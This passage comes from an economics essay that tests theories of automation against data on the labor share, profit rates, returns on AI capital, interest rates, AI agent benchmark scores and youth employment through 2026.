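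In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also attributes the productivity gains behind the decline mainly to a decade of older kinds of automation, to capital spending and to firms hiring less after the pandemic. He says AI's effect so far has been to concentrate the gains in fewer firms.

The labor share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity combined.

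| Period | Hourly pay | Output prices | Output per hour | Labor share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | +38.6% | +24.1% | +15.8% | 54.5% |
| 2024 to 2025 | +4.2% | +2.4% | +2.3% | 54.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | +4.5% | +4.1% | +2.1% | 53.0% |

The fall sped up in the last year, when the share dropped by almost a percentage point. Prices explain this, not productivity, which grew no faster than its average since 1947. In the second quarter of 2026, output prices rose at a yearly rate of 7 percent and hourly pay at only 4 percent, during a spring and summer of what Daco describes as oil-driven inflation. If prices had risen by 2.4 percent over the year, as they did in 2025, and pay had still risen by 4.5 percent, the labor share would have stayed at about 53.9 percent. This is only a rough check, because pay might have grown more slowly with lower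 inflation. It still suggests that the record low of 2026 is due more to pay lagging behind prices than to machines taking over tasks. If pay catches up, some of the fall should reverse.

The early start of the labor share's decline is evidence against AI as its main cause so far, but not against automation. The task-based models apply just as well to industrial robots and office software as to language models. Anyone who uses the decline as evidence of what AI will do has to assume that AI will have the same kind of effect as earlier machines.

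### What computers earn

Computers offer a more direct test, because firms have had decades to adjust to a machine that kept getting cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. They note that it has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

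Income from computers is their quantity multiplied by the cost of using each unit. If computers' share of income fell while their quantity grew enormously, that cost must have fallen even faster. We would expect this if production has weak links, because more computing power adds little once other tasks limit production. If substitution were easy, firms would have replaced so much else with cheap computing power that computers' share of income would have grown.

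The next table shows how strong this evidence is. In its hypothetical case, computers initially earn 4.3 percent of income, and computing power then grows a hundredfold relative to all other inputs while computers keep doing the same set of tasks.

| Elasticity between computers and everything else | Computers' share of income afterward |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.92 | 3.0% |
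| 1 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 31% |

An elasticity of 2 implies a computer share far from the observed 3.0 percent. An elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks, also fails to match it unless computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their income while falling prices reduced it. Jones and Tonetti think this happened, and their model includes it. An elasticity just below 1 with no new tasks would also produce 3.0 percent. The hundredfold increase is only an illustration, and a larger one would move the matching elasticity even closer to 1. The computer share is therefore good evidence against easy substitution but much weaker evidence for severe weak links.

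Other sectors fit the same pattern. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that agriculture and manufacturing have often shrunk as a share of GDP because their productivity grew quickly, while services with slow productivity growth have expanded. Workers in a highly mechanized sector can also keep a large part of its income. According to Jones and Tonetti, productivity in American agriculture grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, almost three times as fast as in private business as a whole, yet labor still earned 43 percent of the sector's income on average.

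Software is the main counterexample. Bontadini and colleagues report that the income share of software-related assets has been rising. They propose regularly tracking the ratio of AI capital income to wages as a test of substitution. If the cost of using AI capital halves relative to wages, that ratio should fall by about 29 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and rise by about 41 percent if it is 1.5. A rising software share therefore looks like easy substitution. Part of the fall in computers' share may only reflect a shift of income from hardware to the programs that run on it.

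Bontadini and colleagues advise against reading it that way yet, because the totals mostly reflect the few companies that build AI. Cloud computing also distorts the figures. When a retailer rents servers instead of buying them, the national accounts treat the fee as a purchased input, like electricity, and the profit appears in the cloud company's industry. This affects comparisons between industries more than the total for all businesses, because the cloud company's servers still count as capital. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates are consistent with weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

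### Whether the AI boom has changed the computer share

Jones and Tonetti took their computer figures from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the AI boom. American businesses spent 73.3 percent more on computers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and about 2.3 times as much as two years earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). After adjusting for prices, the yearly increase was 65.4 percent, according to the Bureau's *Real gross private domestic investment* (2026). This implies that measured computer prices rose by around 5 percent over the year, after falling for decades.

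The computer share measures what the whole stock of computers earns, while investment covers only new ones, so the share has to be estimated from investment. Suppose that computers lose 30 percent of their value a year and that each dollar's worth earns as much as before. Suppose also that spending on them grew by 5 percent a year before the boom, by 50 percent in 2025 and by 70 percent in 2026. The stock would then grow by about 70 percent in two years, while business output grew by 12 percent in dollars. The computer share would rise from 3.0 to about 4.5 percent by the end of 2026, just above its dot-com peak. The decline that Jones cites has probably reversed for now.

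If the computer share rose again, that would not refute weak links. The share also rose during the dot-com boom, then fell after the boom ended as computing power kept getting cheaper. One would expect a rise when AI makes computers useful for new tasks faster than companies can build more of them. The theories' predictions will differ when prices fall again. With easy substitution, the computer share should keep rising as computing power gets cheaper. If weak links dominate and computers run out of new tasks, it should drop as it did after 2000.

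The boom has so far had less effect on the overall labor share than its size suggests, because much of the equipment is imported. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of about $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment equaled 50.2 percent of American growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that figure does not subtract imports. The servers will affect the labor share mainly through the income they generate once running.

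### Which predictions the labor share bears on

The long decline in labor's share counts most against the simplest neoclassical forecast, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1 and capital accumulates without any change in techniques. Capital per worker has grown for most of the past century, so under that forecast labor's share should have risen. Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1, so something else must have pushed the share down, such as automation, market power or the way statisticians count software.

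The decline in labor's share does not rule out Jones and Tonetti's third scenario, in which people permanently keep a few percent of tasks and labor's share eventually climbs toward 100 percent. That climb starts only after machines stop spreading to new tasks, and there is no sign in the data that it has begun. The decline alone does not support Marx's forecast of a falling rate of profit, since a lower labor share raises that rate unless capital grows fast enough to outweigh the effect.

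The labor share series cannot test what happens once machines can do every task. Restrepo's ceiling on the labor share is still so high that every past figure falls below it, and we cannot tell from the series how close wages are to the peak in Korinek and Suh's model. Autor and Kausik found that American wages were still below their peak, but their data end in 2019, and the labor share has fallen further since.

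## Testing against the return on capital and profits

Testing Marx's forecast requires data on the return on capital as well as the labor share. The official American series divides nonfinancial companies' yearly surplus (mainly profits and interest payments, after depreciation and before tax) by the value of their produced assets, such as buildings, equipment and software. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026), this return peaked at 13.6 percent in 1965 and 1966, fell to 6.9 percent in 1982 and again in 2001, and was 10.7 percent in 2024. Whether it has risen or fallen therefore depends on the starting year.

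### What goes into a Marxian rate of profit

Marx also counted wages as capital. In *Measuring a world rate of profit again*, the Marxist economist and blogger Michael Roberts writes that including wages changes the level of the rate of profit but not its direction. The table uses the Bureau's figures to check this roughly. It counts all net output that does not go to owners as variable capital, which overstates wages a little because the total includes taxes on production. It also assumes that employers advance a full year's wages.

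| Year | Return on capital | c/v | s/v | Marx's rate, s/(c+v) | Ceiling, (v+s)/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.1% | 2.5 | 23% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 2014 | 9.9% | 3.0 | 30% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 2019 | 9.1% | 2.8 | 26% | 6.7% | 45% |
| 2024 | 10.7% | 2.9 | 31% | 7.9% | 45% |

Both rates rise and fall together. Over the 20 years c/v rose, as Marx expected, which alone would have cut his rate of profit from 6.5 to 5.9 percent, but the rate of surplus value rose by a third and more than offset this. The ceiling is still almost six times the actual rate, far too high to force the rate down.

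The choice of prices for valuing capital matters more. Kliman and other temporal theorists use what firms originally paid, so inflation affects the trend in their measured rate of profit. Suppose real investment grows by 3 percent a year, equipment loses 7 percent of its value a year, and the return at replacement cost is always 10 percent. If inflation has long been 7 percent, the stock at original prices is worth 59 percent of its replacement cost, and the measured rate of profit is 22 percent. If inflation has long been 2 percent, the measured rate is 13 percent. Part of any fall in such a series after the 1970s may therefore come from slower inflation.

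Jones (2019), in *Depreciation Devaluation and the Rate of Profit* (not the Jones of the weak-link model), criticizes how both methods treat depreciation. Jones finds that a rising c/v contributed most to changes in the postwar American rate of profit, and the rate of surplus value contributed least. The table shows the reverse since 2004. Jefferies, an economist at SOAS in London, rejects the official estimates of the capital stock altogether. Using tax data, he finds that competition tends to equalize profit rates outside finance, insurance and real estate. The Bureau's returns for 2024 range from 3.0 percent in utilities to 80.7 percent in construction, partly because its industry figures count all of business owners' income, including pay for their own work, as a return on capital.

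Many Marxian economists also leave out finance, real estate and government, which in their view only redistribute surplus value. Roberts (2026), in *Global profits*, reports that the rate of profit for the whole American economy has drifted down since the late 1990s. For the productive sectors alone, he finds a sharp fall through the 2010s and a rise since 2020. The Bureau's return for nonfinancial companies barely moved, from 9.3 percent in 2010 to 9.1 percent in 2019. Depending on the measure, American profitability in the 2010s therefore declined slowly, fell steeply or showed no trend.

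### The world rate of profit

Profits cross borders, so Roberts and others argue that Marx's law applies to the world economy, the only one without foreign trade. To test it there, researchers have to combine national profit rates. *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (Basu, Huato and colleagues, 2021) shows that each country's rate should be weighted by its capital stock, whereas some earlier estimates weighted by GDP. Suppose a rich country earns a profit of 8 on a capital of 100 and has a GDP of 50, while a poorer one earns 3 on a capital of 20 and has a GDP of 30. Together they earn 11 on 120, or 9.2 percent. Weighting their rates by GDP would give 10.6 percent.

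Basu and colleagues find that the world profit rate fell from 14 or 15 percent in the early 1960s to around 12 percent in the early 1980s, then recovered briefly and drifted down. From 1981 to 2019 the yearly decline was 0.09 percent of the rate itself across all available countries, and 0.32 percent across only the 25 with complete data. Over those 38 years, a rate of 12 percent would fall to 11.6 percent and 10.6 percent respectively. The 25 countries are mostly rich and do not include China or India.

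Roberts also reports a study of 32 countries by Pooyah Karambakhsh of Sydney University, which finds that the rate of profit fell from 11 percent in 1966 to 7 percent in 2019. In China, the rate fell from over 15 percent to less than 8 percent as industry became more mechanized. *Was Marx Right?* (Rotta and Kumar 2023) covers a shorter period and finds that the average rate across 43 countries declined between 2000 and 2014. In Basu and colleagues' industry data for the same years, the rate rose until 2007 and crashed in the Great Recession, so the financial crisis probably accounts for much of the decline that Rotta and Kumar found.

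The long-run decline in the rate of profit is fairly well established, but its cause is not. That rate equals the profit share multiplied by output per unit of capital. Basu and colleagues find that between 1960 and 2019 the world profit share rose by 0.38 percent a year, while output per unit of capital fell by 0.63 percent a year. They consider this exactly what Marx described. But output per unit of capital also falls in Solow's model whenever capital grows faster than productivity-adjusted labor, and if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, the profit share rises too. The rate of profit fell fastest between 1960 and 1980, when real wages were rising in most of these countries. Okishio's theorem allows the rate to fall if wages rise, so this pattern fits the theorem at least as well as it fits Marx.

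### The record profits of 2026

Roberts (2026) reports in *AI and the profits boom* that American corporate profits rose by $401 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to an annual rate of $4.3 trillion, nearly 23 percent more than a year earlier. He says profits reached 19.4 percent, the highest figure since the 1940s, but he described this in September as the ratio of profits to sales and in October as a share of national income. His September post also puts pre-tax profits at 18 percent of national income. The October description of the 19.4 percent is more plausible, because total sales count many goods several times over and are far larger than national income.

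Axios' *Why U.S. corporate profits are surging* (2026) gives a lower figure for the first quarter, 12.2 percent. It covers only profits made in the United States and divides them by gross domestic income, which includes depreciation. Even this share was the highest since the early 1950s.

The surge is recent. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) show that the pre-tax profits of nonfinancial companies fell by 5 percent in 2025, during the AI investment boom. Roberts attributes the rise since then to price increases, spending on AI infrastructure, corporate tax cuts and the suppression of wages, though tax cuts cannot explain a rise in pre-tax profits.

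In October, *Labour's share* (Roberts, 2026) attributed 29 percent of the $738 billion rise in domestic profits over the year to mid-2026 to technology, 25 percent to finance and 18 percent to energy. Higher oil prices and a stock market boom raise profits without any machine replacing a worker, so automation can explain at most part of the rise.

Roberts also calculates that the rate of surplus value is at a record high. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that such records ignore depreciation. After subtracting depreciation, it finds that labor receives 68.3 percent of national income, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. These shares imply a rate of surplus value of 46 percent now, 45 percent in the late 1940s and 33 percent in the 1970s. Roberts replies that 68.3 percent is still the lowest share since 1948. He calculates from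 the foundation's data that the rate of surplus value is near its postwar peak, 57 percent higher than in 1980 and 17 percent higher than at the end of the pandemic.

Roberts does not think these figures contradict Marx. Marx named a higher rate of surplus value as one of the forces that could slow or reverse the fall in the rate of profit, and Roberts credits it with raising American profitability between 1982 and 2000, after the Great Recession and since the pandemic. The arithmetic is sound, as the table above illustrates, but if the law allows for such rises, it contributes little to the forecast. In June Roberts wrote that the rate may well rise further if the higher profit share lasts, and that much depends on whether AI lets firms shed labor. A task-based economist would expect the same. Roberts differs in expecting a recession if technology profits collapse. Such a recession would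 not settle whether mechanization lowers the rate of profit in the long run.

Ruchir Sharma, chair of Rockefeller International, part of the investment firm Rockefeller Capital Management, argues that government deficits account for more than half of American corporate profits. He relies on a version of Kalecki's equation that includes the government, in which a budget deficit adds to profits because the state pays out more than it collects. The deficit is just over 6 percent of GDP and profits are 11 percent, so the deficit equals more than half of profits. Roberts correctly objects that the equation is an identity and cannot show which side causes the other, but the same objection applies to his own claim that only greater exploitation can explain the rise.

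### Pure profit and unexplained income

Growing market power can also raise the return on capital, so economists estimate pure profit separately. In *Profit Puzzles and the Fall of Public-Firm Profit Rates*, Davis, Sollaci and Traina (2023) use Barkai's method and find that pure profit rose from −3 percent of the capital stock in 1980 to 2 percent in 2019. They doubt the result because it implies that American companies made economic losses for long periods.

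Davis and colleagues suspect that estimates of pure profit combine mismatched data. The required return is calculated from the shares and bonds of listed companies, while the actual return comes from the national accounts, which cover all companies. Listed companies hold about 56 percent of the capital. Their return on the book value of capital fell from about 21 percent around 1980 to 11 percent in the late 2010s, while the return for all companies stayed steady. Subtracting the required return for listed companies from the actual return for all companies therefore overstates pure profit.

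Their study also explains how profit margins can rise while returns fall. The return on capital equals the margin (profit per dollar of sales) multiplied by sales per dollar of capital. If the margin rises from 10 to 15 percent while sales per dollar of capital drop from $1.50 to $0.80, the return falls from 15 to 12 percent. Listed companies followed this pattern after 1980, so a record margin is poor evidence about the rate of profit.

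Market power need not produce pure profit either. Hasenzagl and Pérez (2023), in *The Micro–Aggregated Profit Share*, estimate that the average mark-up over the cost of an additional unit rose from 10 percent in 1970 to 23 percent in 2020. They also find that economies of scale grew, with a 1 percent increase in inputs raising output by 1 percent in 1970 and by 1.13 percent in 2020. A single company with these numbers would make a pure profit of 9 percent of sales in 1970 (1 − 1.00/1.10) and 8 percent in 2020 (1 − 1.13/1.23), so the higher mark-up would only cover higher fixed costs.

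Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, go back further and find that the share of pure profit fell from 1946 to the early 1980s and then rose, but in 2015 was still below its level just after the war. Neither steady mechanization nor steadily growing monopoly would produce this path.

Some economists use the neutral term "factorless income" for what remains after payments to labor and capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, consider three explanations for it: pure profit, capital that statisticians miss, and a required return on capital that differs from what bond markets suggest. They are skeptical of the first, partly because pure profit would have to rise whenever interest rates fall. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025), in *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector*, include factorless income in a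 model of company valuations. Horwich (2025), in *Volatile stocks, stable capital spending, and the role of “factorless” income*, reports their estimate that it was $1.34 trillion in 2024. At their valuation multiple, that accounts for $35.4 trillion of the $81 trillion that American companies were worth.

Investors who expect this income to last will pay high prices for shares, but the income gives companies little reason to buy more machines. Automation, by contrast, should speed up investment throughout the economy. Investment in AI has sped up since 2025, so returns there deserve a closer look.

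### Nvidia's profits and the return on AI capital

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The return on AI capital as a whole depends on what the chips earn in use. Nvidia's net margin of 56 percent, though the best-known sign that AI is profitable, is a cost to the companies that buy them.

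Suppose a server sells for $100 and costs $44 to make, including research. The buyer writes it off evenly over five years, so its average value over that time is $50. The table shows the yearly return at different levels of earnings after electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Server's yearly earnings | Buyer's return | Return for buyer and seller together |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −20% | 5% |
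| $20 | 0% | 51% |
| $25 | 10% | 74% |

The last column compares the server's earnings with the $44 of resources used to make it. In the middle row, AI equipment is highly productive, but the seller captures the entire gain because chips are scarce. In the top row, the equipment is barely worth making. The seller earns $56 in every row, so we cannot tell from Nvidia's profits which row describes the actual economy. A larger supply of chips would move income from the seller to the buyers or their customers. The return on AI capital as a whole would fall only if the additional servers earned less.

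Companies also record the gains before the costs. The seller books its $56 profit at once, while the buyer deducts $20 a year. If the server never brought in any revenue, the two companies together would still report a $36 profit in the first year, then a $20 loss in each of the next four years, for a total loss equal to the $44 of resources used. While orders are doubling, such first-year profits dominate the totals. Reported profits also depend on how long the servers are assumed to last. A company with $300 billion of new servers deducts $60 billion a year if it expects them to last five years, but $100 billion if it expects three.

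The sparse official data on the buyers are not encouraging. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that the return in the information industry, which includes software, telecommunications and cloud services, fell from 13.5 percent in 2019 to 10.9 percent in 2024, as the industry's surplus grew by 18 percent and its assets by 47 percent. These figures end before most of the AI boom and include much capital unrelated to AI.

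Company reports are more recent but overstate how well the buyers are doing. Roberts cites an estimate by Brian Green that the seven largest technology companies' profits rose 67 percent in a year while their revenue rose 36 percent. He cautions that big technology companies booked more than $160 billion in a single quarter from the rising value of their stakes in other AI companies, including $97.9 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent. The national accounts leave such gains out, so these gains explain neither the $4.3 trillion nor any return on data centers.

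Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is harder to inflate. Google's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since the company went public in 2004. That alone does not prove that its investments are bad. Free cash flow is negative whenever a company's capital grows faster than its rate of return, so even a company that earns 20 percent on its capital must borrow if that capital grows by 40 percent a year. Lenders are betting that the new capital will earn as high a return.

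Companies raised $217 billion in debt for AI in 2025 and $445 billion by mid-August 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Roberts. The fuller version of Roberts's post adds about $1.5 trillion in lease commitments and another $1.5 trillion in promises to buy chips and electricity, neither of which appears on balance sheets as debt. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area could spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the investor's servers. The investor then records $10 billion in revenue and owns a stake worth $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

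Roberts reports that spending plans amount to about 3 percent of American GDP a year until 2030. If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value each year, five years of this would leave a stock worth about 10 percent of GDP. To earn a 10 percent return after depreciation, that stock would have to bring in about 3 percent of GDP a year after running costs, or nearly $1 trillion in today's economy. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue was $47 billion in mid-2026, according to Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026). Roberts criticizes this measure, which multiplies one month's revenue by 12 and ignores customers who leave. But it can also understate the next 12 months' revenue for a company whose revenue is growing severalfold a year.

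### Rent, profit and overaccumulation

Marxists disagree about what kind of income companies like Nvidia earn. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that technology giants, like feudal lords, now live on rents from their control of cloud services instead of capitalist profit. Roberts (2026), in *HM 2026*, replies that rent is itself a part of surplus value, so somebody's labor must produce it. He adds that even if all income from cloud services and intellectual property were rent, it would be no more than 10 to 20 percent of American income. In his view, a dominant seller's above-average earnings must come from other companies' profits or from workers' pay. This claim could be checked if total profits were fixed, but they have been growing outside technology too, and both Roberts and his opponents can attribute the growth to lower wages.

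Timcke reads the AI boom as overaccumulation, Marx's term for a situation in which owners have more capital than they can invest at the usual rate of profit. They then turn from production to assets whose prices depend on hopes of future profit. As evidence, Timcke cites rapidly rising training costs, operating losses, dependence on outside finance and soaring valuations. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion by mid-2026. He borrows the historian Giovanni Arrighi's idea that a leading power turns to finance as its dominance fades. New Left Review's *After AI* likewise argues that the sector's expected spending of $5 trillion by 2030 has outgrown its cash flow.

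US evidence on profitability fits this account badly. Overaccumulation implies a low or falling return on existing capital, but nonfinancial companies earned a higher return in 2021–2024 than in any year of the 2010s. A low return on new investment might still explain the boom, but no published series measures it. Timcke also writes that serving an additional user takes minimal labor or energy once a model exists, which is hard to reconcile with his own emphasis on data centers and their demand for electricity.

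If AI cannot earn enough after the boom, its capital will lose value. Marx expected such losses to restore the rate of profit for the surviving firms, which can buy the equipment cheaply. Roberts thinks AI might revive capitalism in this way after a slump. A neoclassical economist would also expect cheap equipment to raise returns. A crash would therefore show that investors had been too optimistic about AI, which is consistent with both theories.

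### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors' expectations also affect the price of long-term loans. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, would rise if markets expected AI to transform the economy, because people who expect to be much richer save less. In the standard growth model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth,

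where γ again measures how reluctant people are to put off consumption. With impatience of 1 percent and γ of 1, growth of 2 percent implies a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 20 percent a rate of 21 percent. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because savings are useless to the dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that rates were far too low for markets to expect either outcome in the coming decades.

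But long-term interest rates don't have to rise dramatically even if investors take AI seriously. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth little to investors in futures where explosive growth has made them very rich, so its price depends mainly on the futures in which growth stays normal. If investors see a 20 percent chance of 20 percent growth starting in about ten years, the 30-year rate in this example rises only from 3 to 3.7 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it rises to 5.2 percent. A half-point rise is therefore compatible with investors seeing a considerable probability of explosive growth, but not near-certainty.

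Small movements are therefore hard to interpret, including the one that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated as mild evidence. Heavy borrowing by AI companies and a budget deficit above 6 percent of GDP could raise rates just as much. The formula also depends on how much richer bondholders themselves expect to become. If they think the gains will go to a few owners of AI, they have no reason to save less.

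### Machines that make machines

A more direct test is whether capital has begun to reproduce itself. Trammell discusses how to measure this in an interview with Forethought, a research organization. The Stanford lab where he works uses the supply-chain measure described earlier, the owners' share of each dollar spent on a product. In electronics, that share has been flat or slightly falling.

The number matters because people are the bottleneck in making machines until it reaches 100 percent. Suppose the number of workers is fixed, the elasticity of substitution in making machines is 1, and technology for making them improves by 2 percent a year. The capital stock can then grow in the long run by

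2 percent / (1 − capital's share in making machines).

A capital share of 50 percent allows growth of 4 percent a year, a share of 80 percent allows 10 percent, and a share of 90 percent allows 20 percent. At 100 percent, capital could keep growing without any improvement in technology, as in the robot economy described earlier. An increase from 80 to 90 percent would therefore raise the possible growth rate far more than an increase from 50 to 60 percent.

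A shortage can raise capital's share of a product's price without any increase in automation. If a server sells for $100 and $30 goes to workers along the supply chain, capital's share is 70 percent. If a shortage raises the price to $150, the share rises to 80 percent, even though making the server takes as much labor as before. Nvidia's margins should have raised the share in this way, so a flat share is surprising unless the data mostly predate the shortage.

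The Bureau's figures for manufacturers of durable goods, who make most machinery and electronics, also show little change. Owners received 18.3 percent of these manufacturers' net output in 2004 and 19.4 percent in 2024. Nearly all of the rest still went to employees.

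## Testing against wages and employment

The theories disagree most about wages, but automation can change wages only once machines do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. AI agents could do very little of that work in 2025 and can do much more now.

### What AI agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already done for clients. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects for a video game and interactive charts. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 29 hours and $633. The agent receives the client's brief and files and submits a finished product. Three people compare the product with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage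 of projects on which it did at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

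The testing conditions have improved too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had only an hour per project. But when the testers extended the limit and installed more software, the next model they tried scored only 4 percent, so most of the later rise must have other causes. The Center for AI Safety now uses a second AI that criticizes each draft until the work is good enough or the budget runs out.

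A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. It also leaves out work that people cannot judge on a screen, so it leans toward images, video and design. Brand and Burnham add that each project comes with everything the worker needs to know, which is rarely true in an office. They expect that even if AI scored very high, professionals would delegate and check work rather than be replaced. The score also gives small and large projects equal weight. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total dollar value.

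Agents did not do worse on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish coding or digital art that takes people hours. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them, and human working time would be a poor proxy for that.

Whether clients use an agent depends on cost as well as ability. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. Suppose every attempt costs $150 and a client whose agent fails then pays a freelancer the average price of $633. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, trying the agent first costs $683 on average, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3 percent it costs $522. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 24 percent. On a $200 project it would need 75 percent, so the freelancer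 would still be cheaper for small jobs. This calculation understates the agent's cost by leaving out the client's time for checking the work, and overstates it by treating the spending cap as the actual cost.

People use AI for much less work than it can do. In its economic scenarios, Anthropic estimates that AI has reached tasks that make up 14 percent of American work, and assumes that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The share of firms that use AI is much larger. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French companies for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions.

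### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic uses the same scale in its own labor market research.

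Employment in these firms grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

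The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Layoffs and resignations fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed.

The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, so it overstates how many jobs have disappeared. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five of the first group become care assistants instead of support agents, the groups have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10 percent, although everyone still has a job. Even if AI caused the whole gap and nobody moved between the groups, the missing jobs would be at most 1.2 percent of the total, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs.

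Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters how people use AI, based on Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude, which separates use that replaces a person's work from use that supports it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) increase in replacement. The effect shrank with age and vanished for the oldest workers. Supportive use had no clear effect on the young but was associated with slightly higher employment of people over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses more easily than knowledge they gain through practice.

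Evidence from other countries points to hiring too, with weaker effects overall:

- In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that French firms' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
- Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that Canadian employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, it grew more slowly for workers under 30 and for people without a bachelor's degree.
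- A later Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure as well.
- The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed jobs has risen since 2019 because unemployed people take longer to find such jobs. Workers already in those jobs leave or lose them about as often as other workers do.
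- An Irish government report, which Gizmodo covered, likewise found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and few firms use it heavily.

### What has happened to pay

Pay has moved much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. Because average pay could hold steady despite falling wages if firms stopped hiring low-paid beginners and kept better-paid staff, they also looked separately at continuing employees and new hires. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, starting pay for young people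 had no obvious relationship with exposure, while for older people it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid, highly exposed occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found similar results for an earlier period in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they linked surveys about chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations to official data on earnings and hours. They found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not carry out whole projects.

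Even where machines take over tasks before capital has grown, pay may not fall immediately. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so lower demand for labor can first appear as fewer vacancies. Automating the difficult parts of a job also tends to lower pay, while automating the easy parts can raise it, so pay in exposed jobs could stay flat because the two effects cancel out.

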